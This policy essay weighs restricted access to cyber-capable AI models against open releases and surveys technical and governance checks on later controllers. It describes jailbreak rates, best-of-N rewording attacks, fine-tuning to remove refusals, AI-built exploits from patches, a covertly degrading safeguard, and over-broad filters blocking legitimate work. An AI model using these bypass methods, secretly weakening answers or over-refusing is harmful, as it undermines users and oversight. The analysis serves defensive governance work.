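The Chinese developer Z.ai used a much shorter restriction than Anthropic's, letting vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks before publishing the weights in August, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Attackers therefore got an open model with the same kind of ability a little over four months after Glasswing began, though GLM-5.3 may not be as good as Mythos Preview.

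That delay roughly matches more systematic comparisons. In July AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined index of hacking tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

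The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. But the gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may make open models look better than they are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If so, a company's own staff have a longer lead over the public than any of these figures suggest.

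Closed rivals can catch up much faster. Two weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat it on key tests. This reduced Anthropic's power over defenders but helped attackers much less, because OpenAI also checked its users. So a restriction can keep preventing misuse for months after the company behind it has lost exclusive control.

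### Did defenders use the time?

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It and its security partners had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629, about 12% of those reported.

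VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even less flattering count of 217 fixes, just 15 more than in September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 new findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, but maintainers have also released fixes for flaws that don't carry that label. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the broader count at 421 in early September. Maintainers therefore fixed about 200 more flaws over the next two months, a much slower pace than discovery.

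People do most of the slow work of reproducing each flaw, judging its severity, writing a repair and checking that the repair doesn't break anything. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. Stenberg found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

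AI isn't yet much help with fixing software vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely blocked every known way of exploiting a flaw without also changing how the program behaved.

Between late May and early November, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports. Many of those reports will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, but about nine in ten would have to be for maintainers to finish within a lead of four or five months.

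Attackers can also learn from a published repair, by comparing the old code with the new to see what was wrong, and use that against users who haven't installed it yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 did this for six recent Firefox releases, with each attack costing about $1,000 in computing. Getting updates to users faster would help against this, whatever developers decide about access.

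Glasswing may have done better with flaws that outsiders can't count. KIberblick notes that the dashboard leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The security vendor SecurityPal (2026) wrote in June that Palo Alto Networks had shipped five times its usual number of patches. Large companies can assign paid engineers to fix flaws, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, so the head start probably helped the large companies more. Paying open-source maintainers might have done more good than finding another 10,000 flaws in their code.

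VulnCheck also linked 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if the restriction worked, so this figure doesn't help much in deciding between the two explanations.

### Putting the trade-off into numbers

To combine these considerations in a simple model, suppose a restriction prevents 100 units of harm a month at first, and less as rivals catch up. After t months it prevents 100e^(−t/6) units a month, so the protection halves about every four months. This rate is broadly in line with the evidence on open models.

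The restriction also does harm in two ways. There is a 1% chance each month that someone captures it, which would do 2,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units a month. It does another 5 units of harm a month by keeping the model from some people who would use it well. Saxe complains about this second harm in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that defenders couldn't use Mythos at a time when attackers were getting open models almost as good as the frontier ones.

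The restriction is worth keeping until the harm it prevents each month falls to the level of its monthly cost:

100e^(−t/6) = (0.01 × 2,000) + 5 = 25

t = 6 × ln(100 ÷ 25) ≈ 8.3 months

If the controller lifts the restriction then, it will have prevented 450 units of harm and caused about 208, for a net gain of about 242. If the controller keeps it for two years, the losses in the later months cancel the whole gain.

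Suppose the controller is sincere and this lowers the monthly chance of capture from 1% to 0.6%. The total cost falls to 17 a month, and the restriction is worth keeping for about 10.6 months. The table shows how other assumptions change the answer.

| Assumption | Cost per month | Worth keeping for |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 25 | 8.3 months |
| Sincere controller | 17 | 10.6 months |
| No chance of capture | 5 | 18.0 months |
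| Restriction prevents only 50 units a month at first | 25 | 4.2 months |
| Capture would do 10,000 units of harm | 105 | Not at all |

If the developer is sincere, the limit on the restriction rises by a little over two months and the net gain increases by about a third, to 317. But 12 of the original 20 units of monthly harm from capture remain, because a buyer, an intruder or a government could still take control from a sincere developer. Outsiders usually can't be certain that a developer is sincere, and someone who is 70% sure should set the limit at about 9.8 months.

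The fourth row shows why repairs matter. If maintainers leave half of the flaws open, attackers can exploit them once they have a similar model, so much of the restriction's benefit is only a delay. Delay has some value, but if it had none, the restriction would be worth keeping for only half as long. Spending on maintainers therefore makes a restriction more effective, and advocates of resilience and defenders of a head start both have good reason to support that spending.

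### Where the model breaks

All these numbers are invented, and some would be very hard to estimate. Researchers can measure how far open models lag, but nobody knows how often people capture access restrictions. If the monthly chance of capture were 0.1%, the restriction would be worth keeping for about 16 months. At 4%, it would be worth keeping for one month. People can use the model to find out which assumption they disagree about, but Anthropic can't use it to decide when to lift a restriction.

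The model also assumes that capture does the same harm whenever it happens, but someone who takes over a restricted AI model after rivals have caught up controls something people can get elsewhere. If the harm from capture fell at the same rate as the protection, the restriction would be worth keeping for 16.6 months, twice as long as in the basic version. The harm could fall even faster if closed rivals caught up sooner than open ones, as they did with Mythos. The shorter limit makes more sense when the danger comes from the system of filters and user lists, which doesn't become obsolete when the AI model does.

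A permanent seizure of power is a more serious problem for this kind of calculation. Suppose a restriction creates a one-in-a-million chance each month that a small group takes over a country for good, and that the takeover would do 100 million units of harm. The expected harm is 100 units a month, enough to rule out the restriction from the first day. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can practically ignore it, and nobody has evidence that could settle which estimate is right.

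Extreme outcomes are possible without a restriction too. A model that helps someone start a pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a tiny chance of preventing that could justify almost any restriction. A comparison that includes both kinds of extreme outcome depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. Looking for ways to reduce both risks is then more useful than refining the estimates.

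These extremes probably shouldn't decide the case of Mythos. Anthropic rated the risk of Mythos helping with biological weapons as low, and a model that is very good at finding software flaws isn't enough to take over a country. The ordinary benefits and drawbacks seem more important here. They favoured a restriction in April 2026, but less so after August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. A future model that could help someone start a pandemic or stage a coup would be much harder to judge.

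### The clock restarts with every model

The calculation so far covers a single model, but developers keep releasing better ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap between open and closed models "resets every release cycle". Mythos alone went through three versions between April and November.

Suppose a developer replaces its restricted model every six months, and each new model is dangerous enough that restricting it again prevents 100 units of harm a month. Just before each replacement, that figure has fallen to 37, which still exceeds the restriction's downside of 25. By this calculation, the developer never has a reason to stop restricting access. Each restriction is temporary, but the access system stays in place, and if the chance of someone capturing it is 1% a month, the chance of that happening at least once in five years is about 45%.

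If every new model really is that dangerous, the restriction prevents an average of 63 units of harm a month and may be worth the risk. But capturing a permanent system would probably do more harm than capturing a restriction on one model, because whoever took it over would also control access to later models. If capture did three times as much harm, the harm from the system would rise to 65 units a month, slightly more than the average it prevents. A restriction of about two and a half months would then be worthwhile for each new model, but a permanent system would not.

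Glasswing moved in this direction in October, when Anthropic merged it with the verification programme, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The change let more defenders in, which reduced the harm of excluding people. It also turned a project with a natural end into a system that can continue indefinitely.

The developer could at least remove limits that no longer prevent much harm. Fable 5.2 still passes flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 by default, even though attackers can now download GLM-5.3 and run it without filters. Some of those limits may still stop careless or unskilled attackers who wouldn't set up their own model. But if Anthropic set a limit to keep an ability from attackers, it should review that limit once an open model offers the same ability. Z.ai avoided this problem by giving up control when it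 published GLM-5.3's weights, but two weeks of testing gave maintainers very little time to repair anything.

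## Which technical designs limit what a later controller can do?

Anthropic could promise to drop Fable's cyber limits once open-weight models catch up, but a later owner could quickly break that promise. The promise would be more credible if breaking it required rebuilding the system.

In 2025 the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with "zero data retention", because it had never stored their conversations. OpenAI may have intended to delete the other logs too, but because it had stored them, the court could order it to keep them.

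### Filtering requests instead of selecting people

A developer can restrict a model by checking each request or by checking who sends it. Fable's filters send requests for attack software to a weaker model, regardless of who makes the request. Mythos is available only to people on a list.

If a developer relied only on filters, a new owner would inherit no list of approved users and no identity files. The new owner could still close accounts, as the owner of any hosted service can. The developer could also run the filter as a separate program that receives the text of a request but not the name of the account. The new owner would then have to rebuild the filter to give one competitor's engineers worse answers. Making the filter stricter would annoy all the owner's customers, including the large ones.

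The main drawback of filters is that a defender and an attacker may type the same thing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had made the filters broader than it would have liked so that it could release the model sooner, and it sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some technical work much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, triggered a filter, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The filters seem to have removed about 70% of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8, although scores this close partly reflect chance.

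Some of this was temporary. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Fable 5.1's filters would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions.

Attackers can sometimes get past a filter by rewording a request. Anthropic thinks preventing this completely is probably impossible. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a technique that worked everywhere, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower one within days.

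Even if a filter treats everyone alike, a company can still repurpose it to obstruct competitors' research, but only by also refusing everyone else who asks about the same subject. Good filters can keep the list of approved users short, but they can't replace it, because a developer that wants a hospital's security team to have the full model still needs some way to recognise the team.

### Keeping fewer records

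A company can't hand over information it never collected. In June, Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities, so the government couldn't make it cut off only foreign users. A developer could apply the same principle to everything it learns about an applicant. To vet a hospital's engineer, it has to confirm her identity and her employer. It could check her passport, record that she passed and delete the copy. That would make it harder to trace her if she turned out to be a criminal, or to recognise her if she applied again under another name, so the developer has to decide how much tracing it needs.

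Anthropic did the opposite with Fable 5's 30-day retention rule, but it had a good safety reason. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect this attack, which would be obvious to anyone who saw all 300 requests together.

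By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the records. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access. These controls help against a nosy employee but much less against a new owner, who could appoint other reviewers or change what the automated system flags. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* adds that Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

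The rule also put customers off. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt it.

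Anthropic has since redesigned the system with more than 100 of its customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns over time and sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in late November.

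With this design, an intruder who wants everyone's conversations has to break into each customer's storage separately. A government would probably have to approach the customers one by one too, though it isn't clear whether a court could reach their logs through a case against the AI company. Warnings go to the customer, which works well when a criminal has stolen a bank's password but makes the design less safe when the customer is the one misusing the model. OpenAI has proposed a similar system that handles this problem better, because its software would also send OpenAI a short signal naming the type of activity, without the conversation itself.

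Both designs still depend on software that the AI company writes. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that even if a company's employees can't see the data, its systems may still be able to, because the software must unlock the conversations to scan them. A later owner could issue an update that sends back much more than a short signal. When the comparison appeared in September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

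In *Covered Models*, Anthropic also reserves the right to modify or withdraw the zero-retention exemption it offers some customers during the changeover.

### Making several people agree

Keeping fewer records about users does not stop an executive who wants the unfiltered model for himself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about this in a Forethought report and recommend security that holds even against a company's most senior people. For example, they suggest that nobody should be able to use a version without safeguards unless several people approve.

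Cryptographers have had a good tool for this since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several people. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder gets one other point on the line. Any two keyholders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height. With a parabola instead of a line, recovering the key takes three keyholders.

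Anthropic tested Mythos 5 partly on a helpful-only version. A developer could encrypt the weights of such a version and split the key among five people so that any three together can unlock them. Because Mythos and Fable share the same weights, the server would instead have to reject any instruction to lift a filter unless three keyholders had signed it.

Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of giving in to an executive's pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. But if all five work for the executive and expect him to dismiss anyone who refuses, they are likely to give in together, and the chance could be close to 10%. Some of the keyholders should therefore be people he can't dismiss, such as outside auditors.

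The same rule makes it harder for an intruder to take over, because stealing one administrator's password is no longer enough. It offers little protection against a buyer who can replace most of the keyholders.

Approval also takes time. A hospital under attack may need an unfiltered model at three in the morning. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities use such models constantly, and they will run fewer experiments if each one needs three signatures. Forethought suggests a lighter rule for some work that could be harmless or dangerous. The company would allow the work by default but log it, and someone would later compare the log with the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more signatures and closer review.

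The weakest point is fine-tuning, in which staff continue a model's training on new examples. Researchers do this routinely, and it can remove a model's refusals. An employee who can fine-tune a model may therefore be able to make an unfiltered version without asking anyone to unlock one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge this and call for more research. For now, they recommend dividing the stages of development among different teams and having a "red team" of testers try to obtain an unfiltered model under realistic conditions.

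### Records that anyone can check

A bank that keeps its own logs under Anthropic's new system still has to trust that the scanning software does what Anthropic says. Web browsing had a similar problem. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves a certificate for Google's websites. Somebody used it to spy on people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar's signature was genuine, and Google had no list it could check for certificates issued in its name.

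Engineers at Google then designed certificate transparency, which they published in 2013. Authorities now enter certificates in public logs, and the main browsers reject a new certificate without proof that a log has accepted it. Each log relies on hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change completely if anyone alters a single character. The log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left that depends on every entry. If the operator later deleted or changed an old entry, the final fingerprint would no longer match the copies other people had saved. Checking that a log of a million entries includes a particular certificate takes only about 20 fingerprints.

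In 2015 Google noticed in the logs that Symantec, a security company, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. The logs hadn't prevented the mistake, but they made it impossible to hide, and after further problems Google's browser stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Apple applied the same idea to AI in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software that runs on these servers and records a fingerprint of each version in a public log. When a server starts, a chip in it signs a statement of which software has loaded (remote attestation). The iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running software from the log can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard for anyone at Apple to send one person's requests to a doctored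 server.

A frontier developer could log fingerprints of its model's weights, filters, standing instructions and rules for passing requests to another model. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who builds private systems at OpenAI, argues that remote attestation and related methods provide stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali also lists difficulties, including software updates, incidents and appeals.

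With a log like this, a new owner, a rogue employee or a government with a secret order could still change the rules, but not secretly, and would find it hard to change them for only one user. When SWIFT secretly gave banks' data to the US Treasury, the banks had no such log to check.

Attackers could study a published filter on their own machines until they found a gap. The developer could publish only the fingerprint and show the filter to auditors, but then users would have to trust the auditors. Emergency repairs would be a little slower. Apple's servers also delete each request after answering it, which protects privacy but would make it impossible to catch someone trying 300 versions of the same request.

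A public record is useless if nobody reads it, or if the controller can also change the software that checks it. Apple, for example, writes the software for both the iPhone and the server. People who use a chatbot through a web page have even less protection, because the company sends the page again on every visit and could leave out the check.

### Fable's hidden safeguard

The first version of Fable 5 is a good test of these designs, because Anthropic built it to give some people worse answers without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage describing this, which Anthropic has since replaced. The hidden restriction applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training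 over many computers, and AI chip design. Users got a notice when any of Fable's other filters intervened.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and a single disappointing answer would have proved nothing. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

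Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after protests that began within hours of the release. A later controller who wanted to hide something would omit such a disclosure.

| Design | Would it have exposed the safeguard without Anthropic's disclosure? |
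|---|---|
| Filters that treat everyone alike | No, because the hidden safeguard was a filter of this kind |
| Collecting less about users | No, because it depended on the request |
| Approval by several employees | No, because it was company policy |
| Public fingerprint of the weights | Probably not |
| Public record of everything that runs | Yes, if somebody could inspect the new part |
| An unaltered copy held elsewhere | Yes, with enough testing |

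Forethought recommends taking a fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and saving it in several places, so that people can later check for tampering. That would be a good defence against secret retraining. But the fingerprint would still match if the company used any of the three methods that Anthropic's original text listed for weakening an answer, because none of them has to change the original weights file. The company could rewrite the user's prompt before the model received it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it runs. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights that can be kept in a separate file.

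A record like Apple's would have exposed the change if it covered everything on the server. On 9 June, every user's software would have found a new component in the log. A fingerprint doesn't reveal what a component does, so an auditor would have had to read the code. To make the auditor's job easier, Anthropic could have built the server to answer flagged requests only with a refusal or a labelled answer from another model. Secretly weakening an answer would then have required a new version of the server's software, which nobody could have run without logging it.

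A log would also have preserved the original wording. Anthropic disclosed in its changelog that it replaced the passage, but the revised card describes the old safeguard only as a "runtime modification" of the model's abilities. Readers who want to know the three methods now have to find a copy of the original card that someone else saved.

Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy wasn't obviously commercial. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes longer to get right. An attacker who sees a notice knows immediately that a request has triggered the filter and can try another wording. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and interrupt fewer innocent people. After the change, the company warned that users might see more false alarms.

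Some extra false alarms seem acceptable here. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but may build on a subtly bad answer for weeks. The argument for secrecy would be stronger for a filter on biological weapons, where one successful probe could lead to deaths, yet Anthropic had made that filter visible from the start.

The safeguard remained in place after it became visible. *Behold Mythos!* objected that Anthropic was still limiting what other developers could build, and compared this to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing programs. A public record can show users that a company is restricting its competitors, but it can't prevent the restriction.

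### Several independent holders

The last row of the table needs someone outside the company with a copy of the model. Suppose the full model solves 80% of a set of hard engineering problems and the weakened one solves 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a tester would have to give each version about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 78 problems.

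That is a few days' work, as long as the tester has a copy that the company can't alter.

Independent copies of the model would also help users the company refuses. A researcher Anthropic wrongly turned away could apply to another holder, and a new owner who wanted to cut off a critic would have to persuade every other holder to do the same.

Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with trusted outsiders, including auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. It says how widely to share depends on the capability. Companies should usually make skills such as strategic planning available to the public, because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe but could give one person a big advantage. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, which is close to what Glasswing did, and several parties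 should monitor their use in case someone exploits flaws instead of fixing them. Only a few parties should have military research capabilities, with more than one government body overseeing their use. If a company won't share a capability, outsiders should at least see logs of its use.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Fable 5.2, as Anthropic does, but they aren't independent holders in this sense. Anthropic's policies "follow the model" onto every cloud platform, and its shutdown in June covered all its customers. An independent holder would need the weights, enough chips to run them and the freedom to continue if Anthropic told it to stop.

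Each extra copy of the weights gives attackers another target. If each of three holders has an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5.9%. For a model with dangerous biological skills, the added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of having several holders. According to Anthropic's system card, a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Attackers would also apply for access from whichever holder vetted applicants least carefully.

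The holders may also not be truly independent. If all three are American companies, one US government order can apply to all of them. Copies also go out of date, and the company might withhold newer versions from a holder that had upset it. If one holder has far more computing power than the rest, it can get much more out of the same weights.

### Whoever has the weights and the hardware

Given time, anyone who holds a model's weights and the machines to run them can replace every software safeguard. A new owner could copy the weights to a server with no filters, no logging and no rule about signatures. Users' software would refuse to connect to that server, but the owner could still use it himself. A record like Apple's protects people who send requests to a model, but not people the owner attacks with a private copy.

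Better hardware would make this harder. A chip could hold the key to the weights and release it only to approved software, so that a copied file would be useless elsewhere. But whoever decides which software to approve becomes another controller. If the new owner can give himself that authority, he can approve his own software. Otherwise he can use the company's data and code to retrain the model, which is slow and expensive but produces weights that the chip doesn't protect.

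These designs can delay a bad controller and force him to involve other people, but they can't stop him permanently. The delay may still be valuable. If removing the safeguards takes three months and competitors match the model in six, he has exclusive use of the model without them for three months instead of six.

Forethought adds that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. An executive might be tempted in a crisis if he could get an unfiltered model just by asking, but he might never start a project that took months and the help of 20 engineers. A more determined leader would be harder to deter, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that such a person could remove many of their safeguards.

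They also expect safeguards to last longer if they barely slow down ordinary work, because a leader then has no good excuse for removing them. Safeguards that other powerful organisations rely on should last longer too. For example, a new owner of Anthropic who wanted to move customers' records back to the company's own servers would have to explain the change to some of the largest banks in the United States, which helped design the system that keeps those records elsewhere.

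## Which commitments bind a later owner or government?

Technical safeguards can only delay a determined new owner. To restrain the owner for longer, other people must be able to enforce the promises that predecessors made.

### Why a king's promise was worth so little

Creditors of seventeenth-century English kings couldn't force them to repay their loans, and Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors in 1672. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, trace how this changed after 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Parliament took control of taxes and spending, and the crown lost its power to dismiss judges whose rulings it disliked. Lenders no longer had to rely on the king's honesty, because he needed Parliament's money and could lose his throne if he defied the new limits. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to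 nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate it paid fell from around 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the end of the 1730s.

North, an economist, and Weingast, a political scientist, point out that "rules the sovereign can readily revise" have very different effects from the same rules when he can't revise them. A developer that publishes access criteria but can rewrite them next week is in much the same position as Charles II.

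Giving more people the power to block a change doesn't always make a commitment more binding. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that it depends on whose interests they represent. The crown's lenders owned capital, while landowners paid much of the tax that repaid them, so a parliament of landowners might have welcomed a default by the king. Similarly, an oversight board of distinguished people may do less to protect a hospital's access to AI than a board with a few members who need access themselves.

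Enforcement also has to be quick. Suppose that cutting off a competitor is worth $20 million a month to a developer's new owner. If a court takes 18 months to restore access and then awards $100 million in damages, the owner gains $260 million. If the court restores access after one month and awards the same damages, the owner loses $80 million. Neither figure depends on whether the people who made the original promise were sincere.

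### Who controls Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that some of its directors would answer to people with no financial stake in the company. The trust has five seats, and Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has since said that they elect them "in consultation with Anthropic".

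The trust gets its power from a special share, Class T. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". Class T seats make up a majority of the board's authorised seats, which include empty ones. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats shortly before the listing, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May, and the trust lost its working majority because it had not yet filled it. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

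Even with a full board, the trustees would have little role in a decision about access. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic refused a hospital, they could raise the matter with the directors and eventually replace them. They also have a right to advance notice of some events, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of most of the company's shares. Either could give someone else control over Mythos.

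The founding terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of stockholders alter the trust or reduce its powers "without the consent of the Trustees". Anthropic had a good reason to allow this, since it called the trust an experiment and might have needed to fix a bad design. The required majorities grow as the trust gains power, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains this partly by a growing need for commitment as the technology becomes more powerful. Outsiders couldn't read the full agreement for three years, until Anthropic published it in October 2026 among the exhibits to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

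### What the stock listing changed

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it gave its seven co-founders a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything stockholders decide. Figures from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, suggest that the founders own only about a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give most of that away. A buyer can never get more than 49.9% of the votes by collecting public shares.

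This protects well against a hostile takeover while the founders stay. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the public's. If fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 days, the share disappears. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against takeovers. The trust's share has no expiry date, so it should give the trust more power as the founders leave.

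Until then, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* after reading the prospectus. The employees will get Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters and which they lose if they join a rival. In a serious dispute, the staff would probably decide the outcome, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. That is reassuring if only the founders have gone wrong, but if the staff share their mistaken belief about what safety requires, the trust can't stop them.

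Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. For now, it is mostly the founders. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Of its four current members, one runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one teaches physics at Harvard.

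The listing made one promise easier to enforce. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets stockholders sue if the directors don't, but in a private company the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, 2% would be worth $30 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A large hospital group could buy that much stock and sue, but it would probably lose. A court will uphold a decision that the directors made with good information and no personal interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

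### OpenAI and the attorneys general

Public officials can enforce OpenAI's promises. Before 2025 a nonprofit board controlled the company's business, and in October 2025 the company turned that business into a public benefit corporation, which investors could own more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop the change but let it proceed after OpenAI accepted several conditions.

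The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

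An attorney general is closer to North and Weingast's Parliament than Anthropic's trustees are, because OpenAI doesn't choose her and can't dismiss her. But OpenAI could still get around the conditions. When they took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee, and OpenAI had a year to find two who didn't. Advance notice gives an attorney general time to object, but the company doesn't need her consent. She also has many other cases, and her successor may care less about this one.

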